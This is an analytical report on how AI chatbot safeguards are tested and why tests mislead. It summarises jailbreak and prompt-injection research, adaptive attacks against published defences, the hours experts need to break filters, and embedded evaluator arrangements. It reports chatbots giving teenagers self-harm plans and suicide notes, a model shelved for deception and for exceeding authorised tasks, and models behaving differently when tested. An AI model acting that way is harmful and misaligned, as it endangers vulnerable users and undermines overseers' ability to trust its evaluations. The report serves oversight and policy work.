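Internal documents can matter even without a lawsuit. In August 2025 a group of 44 attorneys general cited Meta documents that had allowed its AI assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). The documents showed that the company's rules permitted such conversations, which a tester who found one might have taken for a malfunction.

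Discovery is a limited source of public information. The documents go to the other side's lawyers, and a judge can keep trade secrets sealed. Discovery is also slow, and it can't reveal results of tests the company never ran.

A settlement can end a case before the public learns anything. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) notes that the October suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion over children's safety. A payment that large gives other companies a strong reason to improve, but parents can't tell from a payment alone whether a product has become safer. The states could use a settlement with OpenAI to require tests before every major update, an independent auditor and published results, which the December letter couldn't force. A company can agree to such terms even where no statute requires them.

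### Tests with simulated teenagers and distressed users

Outside researchers have tested chatbots by posing as vulnerable users. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, played distressed teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots for a 2025 study and proposed bad ideas to them. The Florida complaint, which says ChatGPT was among the chatbots, gives these results:

| Proposal | Share of chatbots that supported it |
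|---|---|
| A depressed girl stays in her bedroom for a month without human contact | 90% |
| A teenager drops out of high school | 40% |
| A teenager dates an older teacher | 30% |
| A teenager joins AI friends in "eternity" | 30% |

The chatbots did worst on the idea of spending a month alone in a bedroom, which sounds the least alarming. A filter may flag a sexual relationship with a teacher as dangerous but treat a month alone as a request for rest. The sample was only ten chatbots, so a result of 30% means three of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%.

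In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers in chats with ChatGPT. The chatbot typically gave a brief warning and then a detailed, personal plan for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. It also wrote suicide notes for the invented profile of a 13-year-old girl. The group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as harmful. An automatic test that only checked for a warning would have passed many of these answers.

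ChatGPT has run on newer models since these two studies, so their percentages are weak evidence about the current product. A more recent test suggests that some problems continued. In May 2026, Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman simulated planning a mass shooting with ChatGPT, and it recommended a rifle. One journalist's conversation can't establish how common such failures are.

Another 2026 study, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, shows why testers should vary their wording. In this randomised trial, members of the public used chatbots for medical advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A test that used only the first participant's message would have recorded a success.

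The effects of months of use are harder to measure. Florida cites a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT made them lonely, because lonely people may use it more. To test whether it did, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use and make sure they kept to them.

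A provider could still run a good long-conversation test before release. Clinicians would write profiles of vulnerable users, and a second AI model would play each one over 200 messages, spread across several sessions with memory switched on. Reviewers would examine the whole conversation and compare how the chatbot responds to the same warning sign at the 5th and 195th messages. A large difference would show that the safeguard weakens over time.

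Each conversation should count as one attempt, because its replies depend on one another. To be 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in 20 goes seriously wrong, the provider would need 59 conversations without a failure, or 11,800 replies. Software can easily produce that many, but clinicians would have to read at least some of the conversations and check that the simulated teenagers behave like the ones they treat.

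## What testing can show about whether safeguards hold

The figure of 59 long conversations without a failure comes from a calculation that applies to any test with no failures. The same calculation shows how large a test must be before such a result means much for a service with millions of users.

### A thousand attempts without a failure

If safeguards have a true failure rate of p, the chance that they stop all of 1,000 independent attempts to get a harmful output is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Safeguards that fail on 0.3% of attempts would therefore still get a perfect score in about one test out of 20. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time.

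| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Harmful answers a day at that rate, from ten million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last column is calculated as if all ten million requests resembled the ones in the test. If only one request in 1,000 does, a 0.3% failure rate means about 30 harmful answers a day instead of 30,000.

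Tests before release can rule out common failures but not very rare ones. People can't read 30 million answers, so a provider that wanted the assurance in the bottom row would need software to grade them. The software would almost certainly misgrade more than one answer in ten million, and these errors would far outnumber the real failures.

A single failure in 1,000 attempts raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.3% to about 0.47%. A rule that passes a product with no failures and rejects one with a single failure would therefore treat two very similar results as opposites.

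### Attackers who adapt

The calculation treats each attempt as a random draw, which is reasonable for ordinary users who come across a harmful answer by accident. But an attacker uses each reply to adjust the next attempt and stops after finding something that works. Suppose one of a million possible wordings defeats a filter. A random test of 1,000 wordings has a 0.1% chance of including it. A skilled attacker might find it in an afternoon, use it every day and publish it for others.

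A low average success rate for attacks can be misleading. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al.) describes a 2025 public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, mostly by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%, so a company could truthfully advertise that such agents resisted 97% of attacks. But when the researchers replayed a selection of the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

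Published research often tests safeguards against attacks that are too weak. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences whose designers had mostly reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The original tests had used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and Carlini's team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, used much more computing power, and held a contest with more than 500 participants. For most of the defences, over 90% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

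| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks by contest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% | 265 |
| Repeating the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% | 178 |

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring software. The 12 defences included circuit breaking, the training method that helped filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resist attacks that used examples in the prompt. The two results are compatible because a defence can stop one type of attack and fail against another.

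The researchers deliberately gave themselves ample resources, so their results don't show how many real attackers could do the same. They also tested each defence alone, while a commercial chatbot would combine several and might ban an attacker's account after a few attempts. But a regulator shouldn't accept a high score on an old list of jailbreaks as evidence of a sound safeguard, because the provider may well have trained its model on that list.

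### Measuring the hours an attack takes

A determined expert will probably get past a system's safeguards eventually, so the UK AI Security Institute measures how long that takes. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. On the second, it took more than seven hours and a new attack, about 40 times the effort.

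That is progress, but the comparison covered only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was almost as accurate as answers from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Protection also varied widely between systems and types of request. Simple, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Jailbreaks for biological requests were often much harder to find than jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Models that anyone can download were particularly hard to protect.

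More capable models weren't reliably safer. The institute compared scores on a difficult science benchmark with resistance to attacks from the 2025 competition, and found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also credits targeted investment, and gives a figure of about five hours for biological misuse on one model. Regulators therefore can't assume that a newer model will be better protected just because it is more capable.

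The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak is a more useful measure than a refusal rate because it shows what an attack costs. At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, a small sum for an organised group. A novice would need much longer. But someone who finds the same jailbreak online may need only a few minutes to use it, so it also matters how quickly the provider fixes it. If repairs take a month, as Clymer and colleagues assume, an attacker who spends seven hours finding a jailbreak could get answers for a month.

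### Filters and the harmless requests they block

Anthropic's trials of filters provide some of the most detailed public evidence on the drawbacks of stronger protection for users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes input and output classifiers trained on a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, this version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

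The team then built a version that refused fewer harmless requests. It let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-written attacks, compared with 86% for the unprotected model. It needed 23.7% more computing power and increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At ten million requests a day, that would mean 38,000 additional refusals daily, most of them presumably of harmless requests.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight forbidden questions. Within a week, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 3,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak were therefore weak evidence about the more practical version.

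A later system did better on both measures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic and one high-risk vulnerability after 1,700 hours of red-teaming. These figures also come from Anthropic, which has an interest in good results, although it published the earlier failures.

Even a rate of 0.05% would mean about 5,000 blocked requests a day out of ten million. Suppose 100 of the ten million are dangerous and the filter catches 95 of them. If the other 5,000 blocked requests are harmless, fewer than 2% of blocked requests are dangerous. A provider that suspended accounts after one blocked request would mostly punish innocent people, perhaps chemistry students or nurses. It should instead look for repeated attempts and have a person review serious cases.

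Providers should always report blocked attacks together with wrongly refused requests. The first Anthropic prototype would look excellent on the first figure alone.

### Why two red teams can disagree

Two competent teams can test the same product and reach opposite conclusions, and the simplest reason is that one had more time. If an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, a team with an afternoon will probably report that the safeguards held, while a team with two weeks will report that they failed.

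The scope of a test matters as much. A team that tests only biological misuse may encounter a provider's strongest filters, while a team that tests fraud may find almost none. Both could describe their work as a red-team exercise on the same chatbot. Neither result would show how well safeguards work across the whole product, or how the chatbot treats a distressed teenager after several weeks of conversation.

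Testers with more access usually find more. A team that can see a model's reasoning, or attack the model with one safeguard switched off, can tell which safeguard stopped an attack instead of guessing from a refusal. Outside testers with ordinary accounts may also lose their accounts during a test, which could make a system look harder to break than it would be for an attacker with many accounts.

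The teams may not have tested the same version. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and final release candidates. A failure in an early version may have disappeared by launch, and further training could have introduced a new one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that testing only the model can miss the effects of the software around it. She also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

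A model may behave differently during a test than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute notes that models can sometimes tell the two apart. A team that asks obviously artificial questions could therefore get safer answers than one whose questions look like ordinary conversations.

Finally, the failure rate depends on how the answers are graded. Suppose a model answers 40 out of 200 questions about chemical weapons, but only six of the answers would help someone. A grader who counts every answer that isn't a refusal gets a failure rate of 20%, while a chemist who counts only useful answers gets 3%. The first figure shows how often the model's training to refuse failed, and the second is closer to the danger. When the institute compared the two systems, it counted compliance, and warned that this doesn't show whether an answer was accurate or whether a novice could use it.

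A regulator that receives two conflicting test reports should ask each team for its hours, scope, access, model version and grading guide rather than average the results. If the only difference is that one team had more time and found a working jailbreak, its result shows that one exists, even if the other team found none.

### When red-teaming is only for show

A company can say that it red-teamed a model without having learned much. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed cases from industry and a large body of research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They found that exercises differed widely in their purpose, which was often vague, and in what the team attacked, who took part and what decisions followed. They consider red-teaming valuable but warn that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures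 that reassure people without protecting them.

The criticism applies well to the legal duties. If a law requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify any of these things, a company could hire three people for a day, let them attack a part of the product it knows is strong, and truthfully report that they found no serious problems.

One answer is a reporting standard. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for a team to answer before, during and after an exercise, including what the company will do with the results. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit laboratory Transluce promises to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work, what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A reader could then see,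 for example, whether the evaluators reached a favourable conclusion without being allowed to examine the most relevant records.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising assessments around a developer's specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. This makes it harder to run an assessment just for show. For example, evaluators could publicly disprove the claim that "no expert can find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in 40 hours", whereas "our red team found no critical issues" is almost impossible to disprove.

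Providers' terms of use often forbid people to get around safeguards, so an outside researcher who looks for jailbreaks risks losing their account or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) ask companies to promise not to ban or sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and others also propose standard forms for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending a report to every provider whose product may have the same flaw. Sharing reports would be useful because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

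A company's promise to protect testers wouldn't bind a prosecutor, so it wouldn't make tests for child abuse images legal. It could also protect people who call themselves researchers only after the fact. The company would limit that risk by requiring testers to report a jailbreak privately first and to keep no more harmful output than they need as evidence.

### Companies, contractors and state institutes

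A company's own team knows the model best, can test it throughout development and can stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

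This is good evidence that internal testing isn't always just for show, because a company loses money and attention when it delays a release. It doesn't show how often OpenAI releases a model despite a bad result, since outsiders rarely hear about those decisions. The reported problems also didn't involve jailbreaks or harmful content that users requested.

Outside laboratories commissioned by a company bring skills its own staff may lack. For o3, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs alongside the British and American state institutes. It said it reported their findings in the model's system card "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decided what the card would include. For GPT-5, OpenAI lists outside assessments of subjects including long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Most of these measure what a model can do, not how well its safeguards prevent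 misuse.

A tester that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting the company that hires it. Refusing payment removes part of this pressure. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the non-profit accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR assessed several DeepSeek and Qwen models without any company involvement. Anyone can test a downloadable model this way, but they learn nothing about the provider's filters, monitoring or internal decisions.

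State institutes don't need a provider's money, and they may have access to classified information about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Until its trends report, it had shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public report calls the strongest system in its comparison "Model B", so a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't tell from it which one took ten minutes to break. Providers can use the detailed findings the institute shares with them to fix faults.

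### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 both companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this might help. Outsiders had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Tests of that version couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development, and they reveal little about a company's procedures and monitoring.

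Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. It named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
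|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, similar to the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| Who can limit publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
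| What evaluators can say about the limits | Whether redactions affected their findings | How redactions and missing access limit their conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

OpenAI gives assessors less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. But an engineer who knows a test was skipped may hesitate to tell an assessor if the company has to know about the conversation beforehand.

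Apollo Research also can't publish information from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, but readers can't tell how to interpret the missing information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the right to disclose such limits was an essential condition for the group.

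The formal terms of an outside review are a poor guide to how much the public will learn from it. Before the October arrangement, Anthropic could veto METR's review of part of its August risk report and redact any of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on a company document. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Anthropic said its redactions targeted information that could help competitors.

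Deeper access can therefore produce a better-informed conclusion that readers are less able to check. A partial solution is to give the full report to someone with the power to act on it. For example, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality would be a more independent reader.

A delay before publication is easier to justify than a redaction. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before they become public. Publishing a working jailbreak on the day of its discovery would help attackers before it helped anyone else. But the delay needs a fixed end, like the limit in the EU Code, or a company could keep an embarrassing result secret by fixing the flaw slowly.

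For anyone worried about harmful content, these assessments are limited more by their subject than by their terms. The four groups at OpenAI will mostly study whether models deceive or work against their developer, and whether the developer's monitoring would detect this. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four will focus on how easily a user can get instructions for a poison or a plan for self-harm. SecureBio's work for Anthropic may come closer, but a regulator that wants an independent figure for jailbreaks will probably have to commission the test itself.

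EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help evaluators of this kind by 15 December 2026, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent. With public funding, evaluators would not need to choose between a provider's money and donations, but they still wouldn't have a right to enter a company that stops inviting them.

### What providers disclose about their tests

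The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on whether they publish 100 kinds of information, including information about risks and safeguards. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 companies an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024, partly because the companies and questions had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

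Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI received no point on the index for explaining how it acquires training data, because its published sentence on the subject named broad sources, such as public information and material from partners, without describing the methods. By the same standard, a company that writes "we conducted extensive red-teaming" should receive no point unless it also says who attacked the model and what they found.

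A high test score doesn't mean that a company's safeguards work. But an honest report of a weak filter is still more useful than no report, because customers could decide not to buy the product and researchers could check whether a later version is better.

The areas that the index identified as most opaque were training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. Safeguards weren't among them, but secrecy about use makes safeguard tests harder to interpret. If a provider publishes a failure rate of 0.3% on requests for self-harm advice but not how many such requests it receives, outsiders can't tell whether the failures affect three people a day or 3,000.
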